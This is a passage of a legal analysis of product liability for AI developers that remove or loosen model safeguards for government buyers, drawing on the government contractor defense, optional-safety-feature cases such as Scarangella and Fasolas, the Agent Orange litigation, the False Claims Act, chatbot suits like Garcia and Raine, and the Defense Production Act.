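A California appeals court took a different view in 2016. According to Justia's summary of *Kase v. Metalclad Insulation Corp*, the plaintiff had been exposed to asbestos insulation on nuclear submarines in the early 1970s and sued the broker that supplied it. The insulation was also sold commercially, but the Navy had spent years weighing its usefulness against its health risks, and only an asbestos product could meet the Navy's specifications, even though they never mentioned asbestos. The court allowed the defense. The broker had shown that the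 government "made it" deliver asbestos, according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Wilson Elser (2016). The court also held that the broker did not have to warn the Navy of a danger the Navy already understood (Washington Legal Foundation, 2017).

The California court's approach fits *Boyle* better. In the Supreme Court's example, stock helicopters "happen to be equipped" with a certain hatch, which suggests that the contractor's defense fails because the buyer is indifferent to that feature. A buyer that studies a hazard in a commercial product and insists on it anyway isn't indifferent. The Ninth Circuit's point about prices still has some merit, and its rule is easier to apply because a court only has to ask who else bought the product. A plaintiff in California could face either approach, depending on whether the case is in state or federal court.

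### A standard model and a government version

Applying these rules to AI requires inference. Koesters and Lemons doubt that AI fits the defense well, but they do not discuss products that the government buys from stock.

Suppose a federal hospital buys access to a general-purpose model to summarize patient records, and private hospitals use the same version. A summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient nearly dies. The developer chose the training data, refusals and filters before the hospital became a customer, so it would probably have no government contractor defense under either approach to stock products. Hospital staff may have tried the model for a month and liked it, but Ohlin's approval of the earplug didn't give 3M the defense either.

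The answer could change if the hospital had made a specific choice that caused the omission. Suppose the developer showed officials that summaries under fifty words often leave out allergies, and the officials insisted on a fifty-word limit because doctors were not reading longer ones. The limit would be the government's decision, much like the Navy's decision to accept asbestos. A court that followed the California approach might allow the defense for that feature. The Ninth Circuit's rule would still rule out the defense, because the product is neither military nor specially made.

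Some developers also adapt their models for national security users, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Suppose a developer retrains its standard model to refuse fewer requests about classified documents. How the change came about would matter more than the label on the product:

- If the developer made the change on its own initiative to attract intelligence agencies, it is in Aearo's position.
- If an agency complained that the model refused too often, the complaint resembles Ohlin's remark about the helmet. The developer still decided whether to retrain the model, loosen a filter or rewrite its instructions.
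- If the contract listed the types of request that the model must answer, and officials studied test results for that version before approving it, the developer has a reasonable argument that the government chose the new refusal behavior.

Even in the last case, the developer would remain responsible for faults that the adapted version inherited from the standard one, such as a tendency to invent sources. The Ninth Circuit's point about prices supports this division, because the developer can spread the cost of lawsuits over inherited faults across all its customers, but it can cover the risk of a government-only change only through the price it charges the government.

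The table applies the same reasoning to other design choices.

| Design choice | Standard model | Version adapted for national security users |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and general accuracy | The developer's | Usually the developer's, unless the contract specified them in detail |
| Trained refusals | The developer's | The government's if officials reviewed and approved the specific changes |
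| Runtime filters | The developer's, though an informed order to disable a named filter might count | The government's if officials chose the filter settings after a real review |
| Standing instructions and connected databases | The agency's if its own staff wrote or chose them | The same |
| Warnings shown to users | The developer's, unless the agency forbade them or dictated their content | The same |

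Settings menus are a harder case. An official who selects "low" from a developer's low, medium and high filtering options has made a choice, as Ohlin did when he picked one of three earplugs. Rodgers gave Ohlin's choice little weight because nobody had shown Ohlin the design details. A developer would be safer if it explained what each setting blocks and how often the filter fails at that setting.

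### Overstated reliability and triple damages

A developer that defeats an injured person's claim may still be liable to the government under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. *Boyle* is not a defense, because it displaces state law and the False Claims Act is federal.

3M's first payment over the earplugs came under this act. In 2016 Moldex sued on the government's behalf, as the act allows private whistleblowers to do, alleging that 3M had concealed the defects and falsely certified its testing. The government joined the case, and 3M settled in July 2018 for $9.1 million, of which Moldex received $1,911,000, according to the Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The settlement included no finding of liability. None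 of the money compensated soldiers, whose own later lawsuits cost 3M more than 600 times as much.

Suppose a developer tells an agency that its model mistranslates 2% of intercepted messages, when its own tests show 12%. The agency pays $10 million for a system that is worth $6 million at the true error rate. If a court measures the loss as the $4 million difference, the developer owes triple that amount, $12 million, plus penalties, even if no mistranslation hurt anyone.

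Koesters and Lemons warn that statements about accuracy, hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up) and human oversight could lead to such suits. They expect former employees to bring some of them, since insiders can more easily dispute what the developer promised and delivered.

Fina and Suzor describe more obstacles in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*. A developer might say it did not know about an error because nobody fully understands how the model works. It might also say the error was not material, meaning the agency would have paid anyway, since agencies accept some unreliability when they buy new technology. And if the model has changed since the sale, the version the developer described may no longer exist.

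These are good defenses against a claim based on a vague promise that a model is "highly reliable". They are much weaker when the developer had a bad test result and reported a better one, because an agency that tolerates a 2% error rate has not agreed to 12%. Proving the misreporting requires the developer's files, but not an explanation of how the model works internally.

The act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge so, unlike the warning element in *Boyle*, it also covers some developers that avoid finding out about their products' faults. A developer that promises a 2% error rate without running a test could therefore be liable, although one that makes no promise about errors would be harder to sue.

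An agency that ordered a developer to remove a safeguard, such as a filter, can hardly say that the developer deceived it about that safeguard. But if the developer measured its advertised error rate with the safeguard on, that rate may no longer be accurate. A developer that keeps quoting it while billing for the altered model risks a False Claims Act suit, so it should retest the model and send the agency the new results.

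## The bus buyer that declined a safety alarm

A developer without the government contractor defense must answer an injured person's claim under state product liability law. It may still be able to argue that the buyer knew about a safeguard and chose to do without it. The leading case for that argument involves a school bus buyer that declined a safety alarm.

In 1988 Thomas Built Buses sold ten buses to Huntington Coach, a New York company that ran 190 buses. Thomas offered an optional alarm that sounded whenever a driver shifted into reverse. Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, turned it down because "it screams" and he planned to park the buses in a residential neighborhood where people were already complaining about noise. He instead told his drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn before backing up. That September, in the company's yard, a coworker backed one of the new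 buses into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, and severely injured her. She sued Thomas, arguing that every school bus needs the alarm because there is a large blind spot behind the bus.

In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the trial judge's decision to keep this claim from the jury. A product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if:

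1. the buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available;
2. the product has some normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature; and
3. the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for the use it has in mind.

Manufacturers are normally responsible for a design because they are best placed to find and fix its flaws. The court reasoned that a buyer who meets these conditions is better placed than the manufacturer. Clifford had worked at Huntington for over 30 years and had led the state's association of school bus owners. The buses backed up only in the parking yard (New York Appellate Digest, 2017), and the drivers all knew about the blind spot. The case was easier than most because Scarangella offered no specific evidence in reply.

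The buyer must actually know that the safety feature is available. In a 2021 ruling published by New York Courts, the first condition was in dispute because an employer had testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available for his truck.

### The loader with an open cab

In Scarangella's case the buyer ran the yard and employed the people at risk, but the Court of Appeals later considered a buyer that did neither. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader, a small digging machine with an open cab, to clear his family's land. A tree slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him. Bobcat sold an optional plastic door for the cab for $800 to $1,000, and the machine itself cost about $22,000, but the rental company had not bought the door. A jury awarded $1 million and put half the blame on the rental company and half on Bobcat's manufacturer and distributor. The lower courts held that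 *Scarangella* could not apply to a sale to a rental company, which has no control over what its customers do.

Writing for the majority in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore rejected that limit and ordered a new trial. A buyer's control over the product's use is relevant but not decisive, since a rental company can choose its customers and ask what they plan to do. The person who declines the feature also need not be personally at risk; Clifford, for instance, did not work in the bus yard. The court left open whether Bobcat had met the three conditions.

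Judge Rivera dissented. She thought it was the renter who needed to understand the risk, and that a weekend gardener could not be expected to do so after a five-minute explanation. The rental company's employees had testified that they learned about the door only after the accident. She also stressed that in *Scarangella* the danger fell almost exclusively on the buyer and its staff.

The majority is right that the three conditions do not require the buyer to share the danger, but Rivera's reading better explains why the court trusted Clifford's judgment. An employer has to face its injured drivers and may struggle to replace them, so it has its own reasons to think hard about an alarm.

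### New Jersey's punch press

New Jersey's courts have been much less willing to rely on buyers for safety. John Bexiga Jr., an 18-year-old high school student, worked nights at a factory. In June 1966 his foreman put him on a punch press he had never used. He fed it metal discs by hand and pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram. After about 40 minutes and 270 discs, he reached in to straighten one as his foot moved to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

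*Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1972, involved a press with no device to keep hands out. The family's expert called the press a "booby trap". He conceded that manufacturers customarily left safety devices on such presses to the purchaser, but said that purchasers "almost never" installed them. The lower courts dismissed the case because of the manufacturers' custom.

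The New Jersey Supreme Court revived the case. In a passage quoted in Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, the court refused to leave safety to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". A jury may infer that a machine is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous and has no safety device, unless adding one would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

The two cases differ because nobody at Bexiga's factory had deliberately declined a device that Havir offered. But the New Jersey court's reasoning goes further than those facts required, and would give a manufacturer little protection even if the buyer had considered the device. Trial Magazine, which plaintiffs' lawyers publish, states as a general rule that manufacturers cannot delegate their duty to make products reasonably safe. According to *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices*, from the law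 firm HunterMaclean, courts vary, but they most often weigh the risks and benefits of leaving the device optional.

The expert in *Bexiga* described two safety devices, and the difference between them seems useful for AI, although applying it there is an inference. Two buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the press, would have suited every job the machine did, but a guardrail would have blocked some jobs, such as punching holes in a four-foot pipe. A log of everything an AI model does is like the buttons, because it interferes with almost nothing. A filter that refuses all questions about explosives is more like the guardrail, because a bomb-disposal unit could not work with it. A developer could defend leaving out the filter for that unit much more easily than leaving out the log.

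### Buyers who remove the guard themselves

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-molding machine came with a safety gate, and the buyer cut a hole in it to speed up production. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and into the machine. The New York Court of Appeals held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a danger the buyer had created by destroying a key safety feature, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. This is more favorable to manufacturers than the usual rule on foreseeable changes.

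The court has since narrowed this protection in two ways. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) involved a teenager who lost a hand in a meat grinder after a grocery store removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design.

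If these rules carry over to AI, a developer would have a good defense to a design claim in New York when army engineers remove a filter from its model without the developer's help. The defense would be weaker if the developer had supplied an off switch for the filter, as in *Lopez*. In either case, the developer should tell the army what the model is likely to do without the filter.

### How a court decides that a design is defective

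American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The law professor Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business* (2014), traces this test to warranty law, where the concern was that sellers might deceive buyers. The test suits a chatbot sold to the public better than a military system, because ordinary consumers have no expectations about targeting software and a bystander may not know it exists.

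The risk-utility test compares a product with a safer alternative. New York's version has seven factors, including the product's usefulness, the likelihood of injury, the cost of a safer design that still works, and the injured person's ability to avoid the danger. Under this test, a manufacturer does not have to make the safest product that technology allows. As Ausness explains, it has to spend more on safety only while the extra spending costs less than the accidents it prevents.

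A calculation with invented figures shows how this might work for an AI safeguard. An army buys a fleet of supply trucks that an AI model steers while soldiers ride along as guards. The developer offers an optional check that stops a truck whenever the model is unsure whether an object is a person. Without the check, the trucks would seriously injure four pedestrians a year, and with it they would injure one. If a court values each injury at $2 million, the check prevents $6 million of harm a year. It costs $500,000 to run and causes 20,000 needless stops at $100 each, for a total of $2.5 million. Because that is less than the harm it prevents, a truck without the check looks defective.

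Now suppose the army uses the trucks on roads where insurgents ambush anything that stops. The needless stops lead to two more serious injuries among the soldiers each year, which adds $4 million to the cost of the check and brings it to $6.5 million, slightly more than the check saves.

Finally, suppose the developer's tests show that the model often fails to recognize kneeling people, so the trucks would actually injure six pedestrians a year without the check and still one with it. The check would then prevent $10 million of harm.

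| Situation | Harm prevented per year | Cost of the check per year | Does leaving it out look defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | $6.0 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Roads with ambushes | $6.0 million | $6.5 million | No, narrowly |
| Roads with ambushes, including the kneeling figure | $10.0 million | $6.5 million | Yes |

Juries do not have to use a formula like this, and small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. If each injury counts as $3 million, the check is worth having even on the roads with ambushes, because its benefit is $9 million and its cost is $8.5 million. It is also hard to say who should make the decision, because the army knows how often insurgents attack, while the developer knows how often the model misses people.

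### Would an army meet the three conditions?

No court appears to have applied *Scarangella* to an army buying AI, so the answer has to be an inference.

An army that declined the check on the trucks would know its roads and convoys at least as well as Clifford knew his yard. But the first condition also requires thorough knowledge of the product. An army that had seen only the figure of four injuries would lack that knowledge, because the developer had withheld the most important test results. The developer could fix this by giving the army those results before it decides. Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing to drop its restrictions might count as this kind of warning, though specific failure rates would be better evidence.

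The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that some normal uses be reasonably safe without the safeguard. The trucks, for example, could drive around a fenced depot with no pedestrians. A model that only chooses targets in towns might have no such use.

The third condition is the most doubtful when the people at risk are bystanders. The villagers beside the road did not choose the trucks, cannot ask for the check, and may not know how the trucks behave. On Rivera's view, that would probably rule out the exception. The *Fasolas* majority would not rule it out automatically, because it does not require the buyer to share the danger. But the majority relied partly on the rental company having a financial reason to protect its customers, who could sue it. An army often lacks that reason with foreign civilians, because it is often immune from their suits.

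A developer could reply that Huntington was immune too, since workers' compensation law prevented Scarangella from suing her employer. But workers' compensation still pays injured employees, usually through insurance that the employer buys, while a foreign villager injured by an army may receive nothing. Armies have other reasons to avoid hurting civilians, including the laws of war and the need for local support, and a court might give these some weight.

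The exception therefore looks fairly strong for a developer that disclosed its test results and is sued by a soldier who was riding in a truck. It looks weak when the injured person is a villager, and weaker still if the developer knew about the kneeling problem and said nothing. In *Scarangella*, the buyer declined an optional feature, so a developer that removes a standard safeguard because the army insists would have to persuade a court that the two situations are equivalent. They probably are if the army made an informed choice, but the plaintiff could answer that the developer had already judged the safeguard necessary for everyone.

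### Does offering a safeguard help the plaintiff?

Developers might worry that any safeguard they offer will become evidence against them. The legal network ALFA International's *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished* takes its title from that worry. The worry has some basis, because a plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, and this is easy when the developer already sells the safer option, with a price and test results. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove a defect, but it does not cover a safeguard the developer was already offering before the injury.

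Plaintiffs can usually prove feasibility in other ways, though. Bexiga's expert pointed to larger presses that already had two-hand buttons and to companies that sold safety equipment. Someone suing over an AI model could point to a competitor's filter or to the version the developer sells to the public. But a feasible safeguard may still not be worth adding, as the example of roads with ambushes shows.

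A developer that never offers the safeguard therefore hides very little, and it cannot use *Scarangella* as a defense. In New York it would do better to offer the safeguard, explain the risks of going without it, and record the buyer's refusal. That record would help less in New Jersey, where installing the safeguard as standard is the safer course.

### Are AI models products?

These rules about product design matter only if courts treat an AI model as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that product law covers tangible goods, not software. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the claim proceed. The court held that the app is a product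 so long as the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas it expresses, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025).

A missing filter seems to fall on the design side of that line. A single bad answer is harder to classify, because a developer might argue that a mistaken description of a building is an idea or expression. But *Garcia* was only an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

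*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer to the problem of removing a safeguard. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes his parents' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards before Adam's death by replacing a rule that the model refuse to discuss self-harm with instructions to keep the conversation going. OpenAI denies responsibility and has blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

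If the parents can prove the change, the earlier rules would serve as their safer alternative design, much as a model's earlier version might in a suit over a refusal that its developer removed for the military. Unlike that developer, OpenAI had no government buyer to share the blame with.

The rulings of 2026 have mostly been about procedure. In February a California court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT is a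 product. OpenAI argues that it is not, in a motion to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The answer may vary by state. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), Maastricht University law professor Mindy Duffourc notes that courts in two states reached opposite conclusions about the same gambling app. She also argues that AI strains the usual tests because it exhibits behavior, while traditional products have fixed conditions that a court can examine. Plaintiffs can partly avoid the problem by suing for negligence, which does not require a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

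Legislators could settle the matter. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would also treat an organization that substantially modifies a system as its developer. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

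New Jersey is considering a stricter bill, under which chatbot providers could be liable to injured users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill was still in committee in mid-November. It would protect users but would not obviously help a bystander.

### Europe's defense for legal requirements

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one.

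The directive has no general exclusion for military products and no equivalent of the *Scarangella* exception. A manufacturer cannot use a contract with its buyer to limit what it owes an injured person. However, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version, which leads to a result similar to the one in *Robinson*.

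A manufacturer also escapes liability if the defect results from the product's compliance with legal requirements. This defense is untested for AI developers that remove safeguards for a government. An any-lawful-use clause in a contract probably wouldn't count as a legal requirement, because the developer could have declined the contract. Even a statute might not protect the developer if it left a choice about how to comply. For example, if a law required border-control models to answer officers within two seconds, a developer might meet the limit by deleting a slow identity check when it could have bought faster computers. The defect would then result from the developer's decision. The defense would be much stronger if the law prohibited the check.

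## Agent Orange and production the government compelled

The U.S. Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that chemical companies made for the Vietnam War, shows who pays when a product supplied under the act allegedly hurts people.

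Between 1961 and 1971, American and South Vietnamese forces sprayed herbicides to destroy crops and remove the enemy's cover. Agent Orange, the most widely used, mixed two weedkillers, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, in roughly equal parts. Making 2,4,5-T also produced traces of dioxin, a toxic chemical that veterans later blamed for cancer and other illnesses.

According to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996), Hercules wanted all the Agent Orange business, while Wm. T. Thompson Co. took a contract only after the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Both then worked under the act and followed the military's formula. They also had to mark each drum with only a three-inch orange band to identify the contents, according to the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

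### What the companies and the Army knew

In April 1963, officials from the military and other agencies met two manufacturers, Dow Chemical and AmChem, at the Army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland to assess Agent Purple, a related herbicide that the veterans later called the most toxic version. The Second Circuit's *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008) quotes the minutes, which record that "no health hazard is or was involved to men or domestic animals" from the way the military was using it. An AmChem representative mentioned skin reactions in perhaps one person in a thousand.

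The manufacturers knew more about the health risks in their own factories. Some of their workers had developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, and some had liver damage. In March 1965 Monsanto's medical director wrote that dioxin could "very conceivably" be a potent carcinogen. Dow thought that dioxin levels below one part per million posed no risk of chloracne.

A German company, Boehringer, had a safer process for making 2,4,5-T. It ran more slowly and at a lower temperature, which the veterans said left little or no dioxin. Dow bought the know-how in December 1964 and began using it two years later. Hercules changed its own process in 1965, and its product had no measurable dioxin from 1966 on, according to a 1994 appeals court opinion published by Justia.

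Veterans began suing in the late 1970s. In May 1984, hours before trial, the manufacturers agreed to pay $180 million, divided by market share. Hercules therefore got no discount for its cleaner process and paid about $18.8 million, while Thompson paid about $3.1 million. A discount would have been hard to calculate, because the military often mixed different companies' herbicides and stored them in unlabeled barrels. The fund grew to about $330 million and paid some 291,000 claimants, an average of at most a little over $1,100 each. The Second Circuit approved the settlement but called it "nuisance value", because the veterans faced serious obstacles to proving their case. The plaintiffs in another 287 cases stayed out of the settlement and lost.

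### When reordering counts as approval

Veterans whose illnesses appeared after the fund's 1994 deadline brought new suits. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that the government contractor defense barred sixteen of these cases.

The veterans first argued that Agent Orange was a stock product because companies had sold both ingredients commercially since 1948. But commercial 2,4,5-T came in concentrations of up to 55%, while the military's was more than 90% pure. At a 1968 meeting, officials had insisted on 98% purity and a test of chemical composition, despite the manufacturers' resistance. The Army had negotiated these details, whereas nobody in the government specified such details for 3M's earplugs.

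The veterans' better argument was that the contracts did not mention dioxin or require any particular manufacturing process. The court accepted that the companies might have been able to fill their orders with Boehringer's process. That would make the case resemble the air conditioner example in *Boyle*.

The court instead found that the government had approved the specifications through its later purchases. It relied on *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), in which the Air Force had reordered a steel cable for a fighter jet's parachute system after its own investigation found that the cable's coating was easy to cut, which let the steel corrode. The Second Circuit had held that the government approves reasonably precise specifications for a product when it reorders the product knowing of its defect. The Army had likewise studied the toxicity of 2,4,5-T and kept buying it.

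The comparison with *Lewis* is weaker than the Second Circuit suggested. In *Lewis*, the Air Force knew about the corrosion and thought better maintenance would control it. The Army concluded that the herbicide was harmless as used, so it never weighed a risk of cancer against the value of clearing vegetation around its troops. The Agent Orange ruling may also be vulnerable after *Hencely*'s narrow reading of *Boyle*, because the Second Circuit did not require the contracts to direct the feature at issue.

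Applying the reordering rule to AI is an inference. Suppose the Air Force uses a model to clear cargo drones for takeoff and wants to remove a filter that keeps a drone on the ground when the model is unsure whether another aircraft is nearby. It tests a version without the filter, learns that this version sometimes misses crop dusters, and renews the contract anyway. The renewal might count as approval even if the contract never mentions the filter, but an automatic renewal that nobody reviewed would not.

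The court let a study of Agent Purple count as a study of Agent Orange, but both contained the ingredient in dispute. A study of one version of an AI model would be much weaker evidence that officials had approved a retrained version.

### What a supplier must disclose

*Boyle* does not say how serious a danger must be before a supplier has to warn the government about it. The Second Circuit kept a test from its earlier ruling in the same litigation, *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (1987), which requires a supplier to disclose hazards "substantial enough to influence the military decision". The judges thought that a list of every conceivable risk would bury the important ones.

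A supplier can also meet the requirement by showing that the government already knew about the danger. The manufacturers argued that the Army knew more than they did, but the court found the facts too disputed to accept that without a trial. They won instead because the dangers they knew about mostly concerned factory workers, while the Army was deciding whether the herbicide was safe to spray. If the government had made Agent Orange itself, as it considered doing in the late 1960s, the manufacturers might have had to tell it more. The court thought the Monsanto memo did not show knowledge of a cancer risk, because it gave no basis for the suspicion and did not address the trace amounts in Agent Orange.

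This seems too generous to the manufacturers. The Edgewood minutes referred to a lack of workplace incidents, but at least two American manufacturers had already had outbreaks of chloracne or similar problems. The officials apparently treated the factories' safety record as evidence about the herbicide, so an accurate record might have affected their conclusion.

In the Kansas example, suppose the developer's tests show that the model without its filter misses one crop duster in fifty. The developer would have to report this unless the Air Force already knew it from its own tests. If the model also fails when it handles more than 500 drones at once, and the base has only ten, the developer could probably leave that out under the Second Circuit's test. A court elsewhere might read *Boyle* more strictly, so reporting both results would be safer, and it would take little extra work.

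### Hercules and Thompson ask for their money back

After the settlement, Hercules and Thompson tried to make the government reimburse them. Their tort claims failed, partly because of *Stencel*, so they sued in contract. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996 by six votes to two.

Both companies argued that the government had taken responsibility for its own specifications. They relied on *United States v. Spearin* (1918), in which a builder moved a sewer according to the government's plans, and the sewer later broke and flooded the site. The Court held that the builder was not responsible for defects in the plans. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority in *Hercules*, read *Spearin* as a promise that a contractor can do the job by following the plans, and concluded that this promise did not cover claims by other people who were injured afterward.

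Thompson also argued that the government had implicitly promised an indemnity by compelling the company to produce the herbicide. The majority found no such promise, even assuming that Thompson's whole account was true, including its claims that officials had threatened it with fines and knew more about the hazards than it did. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so a contracting officer was unlikely to have agreed to pay unlimited claims. Congress had also passed separate laws that let officials grant indemnities under set conditions, and those laws would have little purpose if compulsion created an indemnity automatically.

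Thompson's last argument rested on the act's liability shield, now section 4557 of title 50 of the United States Code. Under the text on govinfo, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the statute. Rehnquist answered that this is "immunity, not indemnity". A company can use the provision as a defense when sued, but the government does not have to reimburse the company if that defense fails.

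Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have sent the case back to a lower court to examine what the parties had understood in the 1960s. He reasoned that a company that knew what the government allegedly knew would have bought insurance and included the cost in its price, but that Thompson could not charge for a risk its customer had concealed. He also questioned the majority's reading of *Spearin*. If faulty government specifications cause an explosion that wrecks a contractor's machinery, the government may have to pay for the machinery. Breyer asked why the government should not also cover what the contractor pays a neighbor for identical damage.

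Breyer's argument is strong for contracts from the 1960s, when the regulations on indemnity were silent or unclear. It would help an AI developer much less, because the government has since adopted explicit procedures for granting an indemnity, which make it harder to infer one from silence. Thompson's argument also depended on knowing less than the government did, but an AI developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails.

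### An existing model or a different one

The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). It apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare. The episode did not settle whether the act can force a developer to remove its safety restrictions.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. One possible order would require a developer to supply its existing model without use restrictions. The government would argue that this changes only the terms of sale, and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The developer would reply that the restrictions are part of the service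 and that it sells no version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the statute's breadth somewhat favors the government.

An order to retrain the model is harder to justify, because it looks like an order for a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some federal agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The regulations partly support his view, because a company can normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein adds that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws.

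The government could argue that retraining is a service under the act, whose definition of services includes the development of critical technology. It could also point to President Trump's March 2020 order that General Motors, a carmaker, produce ventilators. *Defending the Producers*, an article on product liability for compelled manufacturing, cites that order. But the order shows only how officials have used the act, which carries less weight than a court ruling. Baker's reading seems better for forced retraining, because retraining is design work and the statute does not clearly let the government compel a company to do that.

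Commentators disagreed about which kind of order the Pentagon had in mind. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. Rozenshtein thought a demand about contract terms was more likely.

A runtime filter falls between these two cases. If the Kansas developer already disables its filter for some customers, it would have difficulty arguing that the unfiltered version is a new product. If it has never disabled the filter for a customer, it could argue that it does not supply an unfiltered version. This is an inference from the regulation.

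The distinction also affects liability. An existing model usually has test results and a history of use, so the Air Force can learn about its dangers before ordering it. A newly retrained model has neither, so the developer has little to warn about until someone tests it, and the Air Force cannot knowingly accept a danger that nobody has found.

The government's power to issue these orders may soon lapse or narrow. A stopgap law extended most of the act only until December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). If the act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though existing ones would continue (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but allow compulsory orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.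 A committee approved it 41–0 in April (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The liability shield does not expire with the rest of the act (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*).

### Is a compelled developer better protected?

Suppose two developers supply the Air Force with models for clearing drones. One agrees to remove its filter. The other refuses, then complies when ordered to do so under the act. At a base using each model, a drone then hits a crop duster, and the injured pilot sues the model's developer. Any prediction of how the two developers would fare is an inference from the Agent Orange rulings.

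Both developers could raise the government contractor defense, but the compelled developer might find it easier to prove because the order identifies the exact feature the government wanted removed. If the developer's objections included its test results, they would also help show that it had warned officials. A general protest that the change was unsafe would be weaker evidence. An order that only demanded a model for "all lawful uses" would be as weak a basis for the defense as an any-lawful-use clause.

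The compelled developer could also invoke the liability shield, whose scope is unsettled. In *Hercules* the Justice Department argued that the shield protects a company only from customers whose orders were delayed or displaced by the government's. The Federal Circuit had taken a similar view, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question. The shield's wording favors a broader reading, which would cover the pilot's suit, because the text refers to damages for any act and does not mention customers. On that reading, a developer might escape liability even if it had hidden a dangerous test result, since the shield has no warning requirement. A court might therefore prefer the narrow reading.

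The protection from liability applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. This would matter if a developer obeyed an order to retrain its model and a court then agreed with Baker that the act did not authorize the order. Bullock expects a company to comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and to immediately ask a court to block the order.

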